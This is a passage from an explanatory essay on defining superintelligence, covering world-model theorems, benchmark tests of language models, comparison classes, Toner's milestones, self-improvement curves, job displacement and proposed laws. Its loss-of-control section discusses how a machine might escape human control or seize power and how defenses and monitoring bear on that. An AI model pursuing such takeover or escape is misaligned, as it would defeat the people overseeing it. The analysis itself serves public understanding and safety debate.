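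When r is 2, the robot should press red, because the chance of at most two openings is only 38%. When r is 3, it should press green, because the chance of at most three is 65%. We can find the median number of openings, which is 3, by raising r one step at a time and noting when the robot switches. The median is always within one of the average, so the door opens between 20% and 40% of the time. With 100 pushes instead of ten, we would know this percentage to within one percentage point.

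An imperfect robot may switch at slightly the wrong point. With a failure rate of 0.4, it needs at least 60% of the best available chance. When r is 2, it can press green, because green's 38% chance is just over 60% of the best available 62%. When r is 1, green gives a 15% chance and the best available is 85%, so pressing green would break the limit.

We can repeat this for every action in every state. The method doesn't depend on the agent's design or training. It also doesn't require success at every possible goal, because about n goals are enough for each probability.

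### Goals that end at once

Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about agents that pursue only immediate results, and Theorem 2 shows why. Suppose the robot has to open the door on its next move, by pushing or pulling, and it always pushes. We can infer that pushing works at least as often as pulling. But the chances could be 90% and 20%, or 3% and 2%, and the robot would behave the same way. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at immediate goals, its choices put no limit on any particular P, so it doesn't need a world model.

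This matters for benchmarks, because most of them reward immediate success. A system gets a question, answers it and receives a mark, and its answer has no effect on the next question. Perfect marks on a million such questions wouldn't meet the conditions of Theorem 1, so the system might still be relying on stored responses. (It might also have an excellent world model, since Theorem 2 only shows that it could do without one.)

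But the content of the questions can make up for this. If a system correctly states the probability that each door will open, including doors it has never encountered, its answers are themselves a world model. If we ask which button the robot should press, the one-word answer depends on what will happen over ten pushes. Correct answers to questions like these are good evidence of a world model, unlike correct answers about the dates of battles.

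### An experiment and two extensions

Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random moves, and agents with longer records learned to handle deeper goals. They counted an agent as handling a given depth if its average failure rate at that depth was at most 0.04. The average error in the recovered world model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth, so quadrupling the depth about halved the error.

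Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the conditions of Theorem 1. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which also tend to have odd gaps in their abilities. But the method examines one probability at a time, and Richens and colleagues say that more realistic environments will need better algorithms.

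*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions: that the agent never acts at random and that it always knows which state it is in. Agents that act at random must have a failure rate below 0.5. Otherwise, the robot could choose a button by tossing a coin and have at least half the best available chance of success without knowing anything about the door.

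The other extension is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, as in total darkness. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so once the robot has pressed a button, it can wander at random until it has happened to push the door ten times. It needs knowledge only to choose the button. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. It does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state of the environment, because an agent in total darkness could then be perfect without learning anything. This restriction is serious because most real agents learn whether they have succeeded only from what they observe.

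Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. We could ask the robot to choose between having the door open on the first push and having it stay shut three times in a row, then ask again with four times in a row. For our door, staying shut three times is more likely than opening on the first push (34% against 30%), but staying shut four times is less likely (24%). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the door opens between about 28% and 32% of the time.

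### World models with gaps

Lasting success at every goal may be too much to ask of any real agent. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider agents that choose actions based only on their goal and current state. They prove that, for any fixed failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent of this kind will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

They therefore give a guarantee for one probability at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular P, that P can be estimated accurately from its choices, however badly it does elsewhere. For P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and n = 50, the maximum error is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 under Theorem 1. For example, an agent that shops online has to know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can be quite wrong about pages it never visits.

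This result fits Bostrom's definition better than the original theorem does. A machine that exceeds people in virtually all domains may have gaps in its abilities, and we should expect similar gaps in its world model. But Lu and colleagues' procedure for certifying an agent's knowledge takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that a machine knows what we know. That is less useful for a machine that is supposed to know much more.

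### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often take to mean that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. That would make this later work unnecessary, but Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves far less. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, and it then treats those fixed responses as a model.

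However, the response could be the same in every state. A doorstop keeps a door still by always doing the same thing, and nobody could learn from the doorstop how the door would swing without it. The newer theorem avoids this problem because it recovers probabilities that we can use to predict what the environment will do next.

### Tables that contain a world model

Theorem 1 answers the stored-response objection, which treats stored responses as an alternative to a world model. The theorem applies to any agent that succeeds, including one that looks up every action in a table. If the table has a good response for every goal, we can recover the environment's probabilities from it, so the table contains a world model.

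Nobody could build such a table. By Cifuentes's formula, the environment with 20 states and 5 actions has more than 10^3000 goals of depth 50, even if we count only goals with two alternatives, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A full world model for the same environment needs at most 2,000 numbers (20 × 5 × 20). Any real machine that succeeds at a large share of those goals must therefore work out its responses from something far more compact than a table.

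But a machine can contain the right information and be unable to use it. Someone who knew the 20-state environment could list the correct choices for only the goals that the proof requires, which comes to about 100,000 choices at depth 50. We could recover every probability from this list, yet a machine that followed it would have no way to choose actions for any other goal.

Richens and colleagues claim only that the information is present in how the agent chooses, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense. Brooks can therefore reasonably reply that he rejected explicit representations, and that information scattered through a robot's reflexes isn't explicit. Critics can also still argue that understanding requires consciousness, a question that Bostrom's definition sets aside and the theorem doesn't address.

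A system may also benefit from learning a world model without using it to choose each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes Fast-WAM, a system trained jointly to predict future images and to choose actions. In use, it can skip the predictions and still choose actions about as well as systems that make them. Learning to predict may have given it useful responses that it can apply directly, as an experienced driver brakes without first imagining a crash.

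### Predicting and explaining

An agent that predicts the results of its actions may still not know what causes what. Suppose that whenever a robot pulls a lever, a lamp lights up and a bell rings at the same moment. The lamp may set off the bell, or the bell may switch on the lamp. The robot can achieve any goal involving the two without knowing which. But if someone removes the lamp, the robot will need to know which one triggers the other to predict whether the lever will still ring the bell.

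In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned the causes. Success in many environments is therefore evidence of deeper knowledge than success at many goals in one environment. This supports including the phrase "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's informal definition, since a machine that could solve only familiar kinds of problems might never have to learn why its methods work.

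People also disagree about how much a world model has to contain. Zhu finds the term surprisingly ambiguous because researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict both observations and actions. He defines it broadly, as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. By that definition, a learned map of a city is a world model even though it does not predict traffic. Richens and colleagues would require a world model to predict what each action leads to.

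An experiment with planets shows why the choice matters. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a model on planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' paths very accurately. To test what it had learned, they gave it a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated. The formula they found behind its predictions of the forces on the planets was a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and compares the model to Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits before Newton explained it.

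This system predicted the next state well, at least for orbits like those it had seen, but it did not contain the law behind the orbits. Whether it had a world model depends on which of these the term requires. An astronomer who knows Newton's law can also work out what would happen if a star passed close by. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to the orbit model because the model took no actions. An agent that had to steer spacecraft to many different destinations would have had more need to get the forces right.

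### Tests of language models

LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. But GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which it could hardly have done without predicting the effects of its moves. In Zeng and colleagues' harness, a model writes a program for each game that serves as an explicit world model. However, these games are much simpler than a hospital or a family.

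Other recent tests give more mixed results. *World Agent* (2026) has a language model run a simulated world. In one part, the model must update the world to match the events of a story, keeping the events in order and not letting effects occur without their causes. In another, it sees only part of the world and must predict how the rest will develop and act toward a goal. All eight models tested did worse as the researchers removed structure they had built into the world, and all were weakest at checking causal relations.

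*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current agents as implicit and fragmented. An agent may have some of its knowledge in the language model, some in its instructions and some in the software around it, which makes that knowledge hard to inspect and update.

Some of the more negative findings are old. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 study in which leading models often failed to predict the next state of a text game exactly. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes the player hadn't caused, such as water coming to a boil. The survey also reports that models trained further on an environment predict it much better than models given only a description of it. So a poor result may reflect a lack of experience with that environment more than an inability to model it.

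The way researchers run a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) asks five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to write out the states, actions and probabilities of various games and social situations. It checks whether each world model runs and how well it matches a reference version. This directly tests what a model can make explicit. But the researchers switched off the models' reasoning and compared the versions over at most three steps, so the test can't show how well a model would do with reasoning on, or how its errors would build up over a long plan.

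Current language models therefore seem to have partial world models that work best where the rules are clear. A superintelligence would most need reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions and distant results, but Zhu cautions that training on text doesn't guarantee them.

### Whether to require a world model

Adding a world model to Bostrom's definition as a separate requirement would exclude very few machines. Many of the domains he includes, such as running a company or treating a patient, involve long series of actions whose results depend on one another. A machine that greatly exceeded people in these domains would have to contain a lot of information about how those domains work. Machines that succeed only at isolated questions are the most likely to lack this information, and they already fail the definition because they can't do most of what people do.

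The requirement would also be hard to apply, since people would have to agree on what counts as a world model. It would be more useful for tests of superintelligence to include long tasks in changing and unfamiliar conditions. A machine that passed them would be unlikely to depend on stored responses, whether or not we called its knowledge a world model.

### Lawrence on why people need models

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence offers a different explanation of why people have world models. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compares how fast people and computers think with how fast they can communicate:

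embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

He estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations a second, while a person can communicate at most about 100 bits a second, which gives a factor of around 10^16. An ordinary desktop computer has a factor of about 10, because it can send out its results almost as quickly as it produces them. The estimate for the brain is very rough, but even if it were a million times too high, the brain's factor would still be far larger than the computer's.

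Lawrence argues that because people can share only a tiny fraction of what they think, they can't all use one common model of the world. Each person has to maintain their own, including models of other people. These models let a small signal convey a lot. In one of his examples, a man comes home, finds his partner sitting in silence and goes to make her favorite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realizes he already knows her mother has died.

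A narrow channel also gives people a reason to use abstractions, since a speaker with only a few words has to choose ones that stand for a lot. Computers that can copy whole files to each other have less need for abstractions. Lawrence had used this difference to argue against Bostrom in *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of *Superintelligence*. He wrote that if our emotional intelligence results from our limited communication, a machine may be unable to reproduce it without having the same limits. It might then be impossible for any machine to exceed people in every respect.

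This is a plausible account of how people came to understand one another, but a machine might not have to acquire the skill in the same way. Doctors can predict the course of diseases they have never had. A machine with a good enough model of the couple could work out what the sound of the kettle would mean to her, even if the machine itself could send a billion bits a second. Bostrom's definition requires it to do better than people at such things, by whatever method.

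Lawrence's other argument about abstraction applies to machines as well as people. The world is too complex to simulate exactly, so every predictor has to simplify it. Each simplification introduces some error, and the errors grow as we look further ahead, until more computing power hardly helps. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorem that no agent can reliably achieve long-range goals in an environment whose workings it can't learn. A superintelligence might forecast next week's weather far better than any meteorologist and still have little idea whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

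## Where the line is drawn, and what it marks

Even if we knew everything a machine could do, we would still have to decide which humans it has to beat, and under what conditions, before we could say whether it "greatly exceeds" humans. Suppose a machine designs a bridge in a day, and a firm of fifty engineers takes three months to design an equally good one. The machine easily beats any single engineer, who would need more than twelve years. It also beats the firm if the client wants the design tomorrow, but without a deadline they are equal. If the engineers can use a copy of the machine, they are equal even with the deadline.

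A definition of superintelligence needs a comparison class (the people or groups the machine must outperform), a rule about which tools they can use, a time limit, and a margin by which the machine must outperform them. Bostrom's 2014 definition leaves all four vague.

### Individuals, teams and humanity

Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with the cleverest individual. Since nobody is best at everything, such a machine has to beat the best person in each domain. A system that only equaled the best person in every domain would already be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived. Genewein and colleagues say that even a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, although it would fall short of their own definition.

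The most capable person is a poor standard for jobs that nobody can do alone. A machine might be a better engineer than anyone alive and still design a worse airliner than a manufacturer with thousands of staff. If we want to know whether machines could outcompete companies and governments, we should compare them with those organizations, not with individuals.

But a group isn't always better than the best individual. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by considering the best result that people recruited from all of humanity could achieve, whether alone or in a well-coordinated group of the ideal size. That result might come from one grandmaster for chess and from several thousand engineers for an airliner.

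The highest standard compares a machine with humanity as a whole, but its meaning is unclear because eight billion people have never worked together on anything. A machine that tried to seize power would face only the people who managed to organize against it, so it could win without being more capable than everyone combined. It is also hard to say what counts as one machine. A thousand copies of a program that share plans are more like one large opponent than a thousand small ones, but if the copies can't coordinate, people can deal with them separately.

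### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He says a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

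An ordinary student could write the same thesis as a speed superintelligence if given a few years, so whether the superintelligence exceeds us depends on the time limit. For a collective superintelligence, it depends on how many people we compare it with. A million copies of a competent engineer would outperform any one engineer, but their only advantage over a million human engineers might be better coordination. A quality superintelligence would outperform any number of people under any time limit, just as no number of dogs could design a bridge.

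Bostrom adds that any of these forms could eventually invent the technology to create the others. If so, which form comes first may matter little in the long run, though it could be very important in a week-long emergency.

Some people deny that quality superintelligence is possible. They point out that researchers who expect machines to surpass us cite faster hardware, larger memories and instant sharing of knowledge. All of these help a machine do the same kinds of thinking that people do, so the "super" describes the equipment, not the intelligence. On this view, a superintelligence would differ from us as a dragster differs from a bicycle, which is slower but also moves on wheels. They add that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so a result that nobody could ever understand wouldn't be a product of intelligence.

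Genewein and colleagues' own list of the advantages of digital minds partly supports this argument. The advantages are faster input and output, faster processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and sharing of experience. They expect the gap between people and machines to widen as computing power increases, because AI systems benefit from faster computers much more than people do.

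However, "enough time" could mean far longer than a human life. If a machine justified a new drug with a billion pages of reasoning, someone who read 100 pages a day would need about 27,000 years to check it. Even if we called that a difference in equipment, no human could read all the reasoning. Following an explanation is also much easier than finding one. Most students can follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but few would have thought of it.

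Bostrom's definition doesn't specify where a superintelligence's advantage must come from, so a merely "super-equipped" machine could meet it. The argument matters more for what we should expect from machines near the line than for the definition itself. If machines surpass us only through speed and numbers, they may never think in a new way, and we would face familiar mistakes on a much larger scale. A badly designed system in charge of a power grid could still do enormous damage before anyone noticed, even if it had no thoughts that a person couldn't have.

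### Google DeepMind's line

Genewein and colleagues describe in unusual detail the group of humans that a superintelligence has to outperform. The group consists of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a large corporation or an entire specialized field of research. They work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. A superintelligence has to outperform them reliably, and in about a tenth of the time or less. Genewein and colleagues chose such a large group partly because a superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and with a high bar they don't have to decide whether those copies are an individual or a group.

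A group of 30,000 experts working for ten years would put in 300,000 years of work, and the machine would have one year to do better. The speed requirement matters most for problems where an answer can't be better than correct. If the experts proved a theorem in ten years, a machine could hardly beat them except by proving it sooner.

Speed also gives us a unit for measuring the margin over humans. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning about superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". We know what it means for a machine to be 1,000 times as fast as a person at some task, but there is no agreed unit for "smarter".

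Genewein and colleagues fix the date at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools and education improve. If the comparison class could use whatever tools were available at the time, the standard would keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem, so no machine could ever exceed them. Genewein and colleagues say ten years and the technology of 2010 wouldn't be enough to do this. There is some historical evidence for this, since AI researchers started with that technology and ten years later had built AlphaGo and GPT-3, which were impressive but nowhere near superintelligence.

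Nobody could hold this contest, since today's experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010. A rough substitute would be to train a machine only on material from before 2010, give it a year, and compare its results with what a whole research field achieved by 2020. Real fields are badly coordinated, so beating one would be easier than beating the group that Genewein and colleagues imagine, but a machine that couldn't do even that would clearly fall short.

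The fixed date keeps the standard stable but makes it less relevant as time passes. A machine that could outperform the experts of 2010 might do much worse than people with the tools of 2050. Anyone worried about losing control of a machine, or losing a job to one, needs to know how it compares with people who have current tools, including other AI systems.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. This removes the problem of tools, because the people can use the best tool available, the system itself. The definition also requires the system to be far ahead of people. If it were only slightly better than them at everything, 10,000 helpers could still take over part of the work and improve the result.

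In chess, the two definitions led to different conclusions for years. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, strong players working with chess programs could still beat programs playing alone, so people could still contribute even though a machine had surpassed the best individual. Genewein and colleagues note that the obsolescence definition could be much harder to meet than theirs if AI tools keep making people more capable. They also warn against taking its name literally, because people would still have to decide which results were useful or worthwhile. They therefore keep the definition based on 2010.

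They don't think the exact position of the line matters much, since they treat intelligence as a continuum and need only a significant difference between AGI and superintelligence. This is reasonable in a report about how AI might get from one to the other, but a government that wanted to ban the development of superintelligence would have to decide exactly where it begins.

### Milestones with consequences

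People who call Bostrom's definition too thin suspect that a machine could cross the line without anything important changing. In 2026, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner raised a similar problem about AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the term pointed in a useful direction. Now the best systems meet some definitions and fail others, so two people who discuss AGI may have very different machines in mind.

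Toner thinks that anyone who expects a sudden change should name the milestone that will cause it and explain why. She suggests AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, which could make people dispensable; AI that fully automates AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion; and AI as adaptable as people, which could lead to massive job losses. She also mentions AI that becomes conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how we treat it. Bostrom's definition leaves out consciousness, so it can't mark that milestone.

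She calls superintelligence a fuzzy cloud too, though one still far enough away for the word to be useful. For people who expect AI to transform the world, she recommends vivid predictions instead, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. Such events would be easy to recognize, but they would come after the change, so they can't serve as warnings. Her other milestones are more useful for testing the definition, because each one pairs a property of AI with a reason to expect a particular result.

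### Loss of control

A machine needs more than broad capacity to escape human control. It also needs a goal that human control would interfere with, access to the world, and opponents who fail to stop it. If one of two identical machines answers chemistry questions on an isolated computer and the other runs a country's power grid with nobody monitoring it, their capacities are the same, but the second is in a far better position to take over.

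A machine might also take over without being superintelligent. Some people have conquered much of the known world although they were cleverer than those around them in only a few ways. A machine that was superb at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at chemistry and law might do something similar. Nor does superintelligence guarantee a successful takeover. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a machine far above the human level would be limited by physics and computation, and so wouldn't be omnipotent.

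Some people who worry about AI risk use the term "overwhelming superintelligence" to name the danger more directly. It means a machine that could strategically outthink all of humanity, so that people would have to become several orders of magnitude smarter to keep up. A moderate superintelligence, by contrast, outperforms any individual, but people might still be able to control it. Those who draw this distinction don't consider moderate superintelligence safe, because if companies ran many such machines and gave them a lot of freedom, the machines might gradually gain power or build an overwhelming superintelligence.

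One objection to "overwhelming" is that a machine's ability to overwhelm us depends on our defenses as well as its intelligence. If we secured our computer networks and monitored AI systems better, the same machine might no longer be overwhelming. Critics therefore prefer "takeover-capable", which doesn't imply superintelligence. Supporters of "overwhelming" reply that this dependence is an advantage, because strengthening our defenses is a real way to reduce the danger. Both sides seem right about the facts. Control depends on the relation between a machine and the world around it, which we can't determine from the machine's abilities alone.

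Another objection is that the term can blur the difference between a machine that nobody could control and one that could build such a machine. The second may need a lot of computing power to build the first, so we could still stop it by withholding that computing power. That might not work against the first.

Toner's milestone of self-sufficiency adds a physical requirement. While a machine depends on people to mine metal, make chips and repair power stations, getting rid of those people would defeat most of its goals. It could do without them only if it had robots to do all of this work. A superintelligence could design such robots, but people would have to build the first ones, so it might depend on them for years after crossing Bostrom's line.

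The best defense of the line is that it marks the point where we can no longer rely on a machine's weakness to keep us safe. If a machine is worse than ordinary people at hacking, persuasion and planning, we can be fairly confident that it couldn't take over even if it tried. Once it greatly exceeds us in virtually all domains, we would have to rely on its having acceptable goals, or on restrictions that work against an opponent much cleverer than we are. This is an important change, but it probably won't happen all at once. A machine with uneven abilities might stop being weak at hacking years before it stops being weak at persuasion.

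### Self-improvement

As Chalmers's argument implies, a machine skilled enough at AI research might start an intelligence explosion before it met Bostrom's definition. A machine that surpassed us at everything could still improve slowly if it lacked computing power or if each advance required a huge experiment.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on computing power for AI, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of it. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. AI's capabilities will grow exponentially if they grow in proportion to effective compute, but will advance by only one step a year if each equal step needs ten times as much effective compute as the last.

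Self-improvement could make growth faster than exponential. Let x be a system's ability at AI research, starting at 1. If x always grows at 10% a year, then after t years

x = e^(0.1t)

But if better systems speed up the research, so that the growth rate is 10% multiplied by x, then

x = 1 / (1 − 0.1t)

| Years | Constant growth rate | Growth rate that rises with x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
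| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |

At ten years, the second formula gives infinity. No real system can become infinitely capable, and Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to flatten the curve long before that, though nobody knows when. The two curves are nearly identical in the first year, so we may not be able to tell from early measurements which one we are on. Neither curve changes at the point where the system starts to exceed people in most other domains. If there is a threshold for self-improvement, we should look for it in the pace of AI research.

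Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected.

A company can apply this threshold without deciding whether its models are superintelligent. The threshold doesn't depend on how good they are at poetry or giving advice, and it concerns something with obvious consequences. But a company that waited to observe a dangerous acceleration might be too late to respond, so there is good reason to count expected acceleration too. That requires forecasting what future models will be able to do, so capacity still matters, though mainly capacity for AI research.

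### Economic replacement

Whether machines replace workers depends on price as well as ability. A machine that argued cases better than the best barrister, at $10 million a case, would put few lawyers out of work. One that was as good as an average lawyer, but cost a dollar a case, would put many more out of work, if clients trusted it and the courts allowed it.

Genewein and colleagues think something like this could happen even if the best systems stopped improving. They estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by at least 75% each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They call the resulting spread of cheap, standardized mental work "cognitive industrialization". Costs could fall less if companies used much of the new computing power for research, or if customers needed the latest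 and most expensive models. A company defending itself against hackers, for example, may need a model at least as good as theirs.

Any tasks that machines can't do will limit the effect. Suppose a project takes a worker ten hours, and a machine can do nine hours' worth of it almost instantly. The worker can now finish ten times as many projects, but each still takes an hour of her time. If customers want ten times as much of the work at the lower price, nobody has to lose a job, but if demand stays the same, one worker can replace ten.

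Toner's milestone of human-level adaptability marks a more permanent change. In the past, people whose jobs disappeared could often learn work that machines couldn't do. If AI could learn any new job as easily as people can, displaced workers might have no other work to move to. Such an AI would only have to match people, so this change could also come before superintelligence. But Bostrom's definition covers only cognitive performance, so a superintelligence without good robots would leave plumbers in work. Laws and customers could protect other jobs, such as those of judges and priests, no matter how well machines could do them.

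### Legal and political definitions

Since these changes could come at different times, anyone writing a law about superintelligence has to choose what the law is meant to prevent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

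This definition is close to Bostrom's, but "all humans" rules out a comparison with only typical people. The phrase could still mean each human separately or all of them working together, and an aircraft manufacturer is much harder to outperform than any one of its engineers. "Significantly" is as vague as "greatly". These ambiguities matter little in a public appeal, which can succeed if people agree on the general direction, but a law with prison sentences has to be more exact.

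Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a law in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second is a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. People who break the ban could get up to 20 years in prison.

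The definition based on human performance sets a much lower bar than Bostrom's. A machine only has to match people, and a "broad range" may be far less than "virtually all". Most people would call such a machine AGI. A prosecutor might argue that some current systems already qualify, since the best models outscored people even on Kelly and colleagues' exam, whose questions were meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. A defense lawyer could reply that these systems still do worse than experts at many tasks, because the definition doesn't say which people to compare them with.

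The definition based on disempowerment describes the danger directly, as "overwhelming superintelligence" does, and it would cover a machine that was dangerous but not broadly capable. However, it is harder to apply. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try. The answer would also depend partly on how well the government defended itself, so a system might become illegal because a country neglected its computer security.

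According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection is strongest for deception, since even a poker program can bluff. A ban on weapons assistance is easier to justify, because helping someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not it is a step toward superintelligence.

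President Trump has instead widened the term. On September 29, 2026, he ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official documents. According to Roll Call, he had complained the week before that the word "artificial" makes AI sound fake. The law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order leaves existing laws and regulations unchanged. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever an existing statute already counts as AI: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives".

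By that definition, a spam filter and a mediocre chess program are both Super Intelligence. Read strictly, it might even exclude a machine that chose its own objectives, which many people would consider a better candidate for the name. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, but only Congress can write it into law.

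Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have also shifted from "AI" to "superintelligence" on calls with investors, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*, which objects that calling something "super" doesn't make it so. Their usage weakens Toner's case for keeping the word. She thought superintelligence was still far enough away for the term to give people a shared sense of direction, but it can do that only if most speakers use it for something that doesn't exist yet.

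Giella reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and that several federal agencies now use both terms, sometimes on the same web page. Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to reserve "SI" for leading language models that have cleared, or nearly cleared, what he calls "the high bar of super intelligence". To do that, Congress would first have to define the bar.
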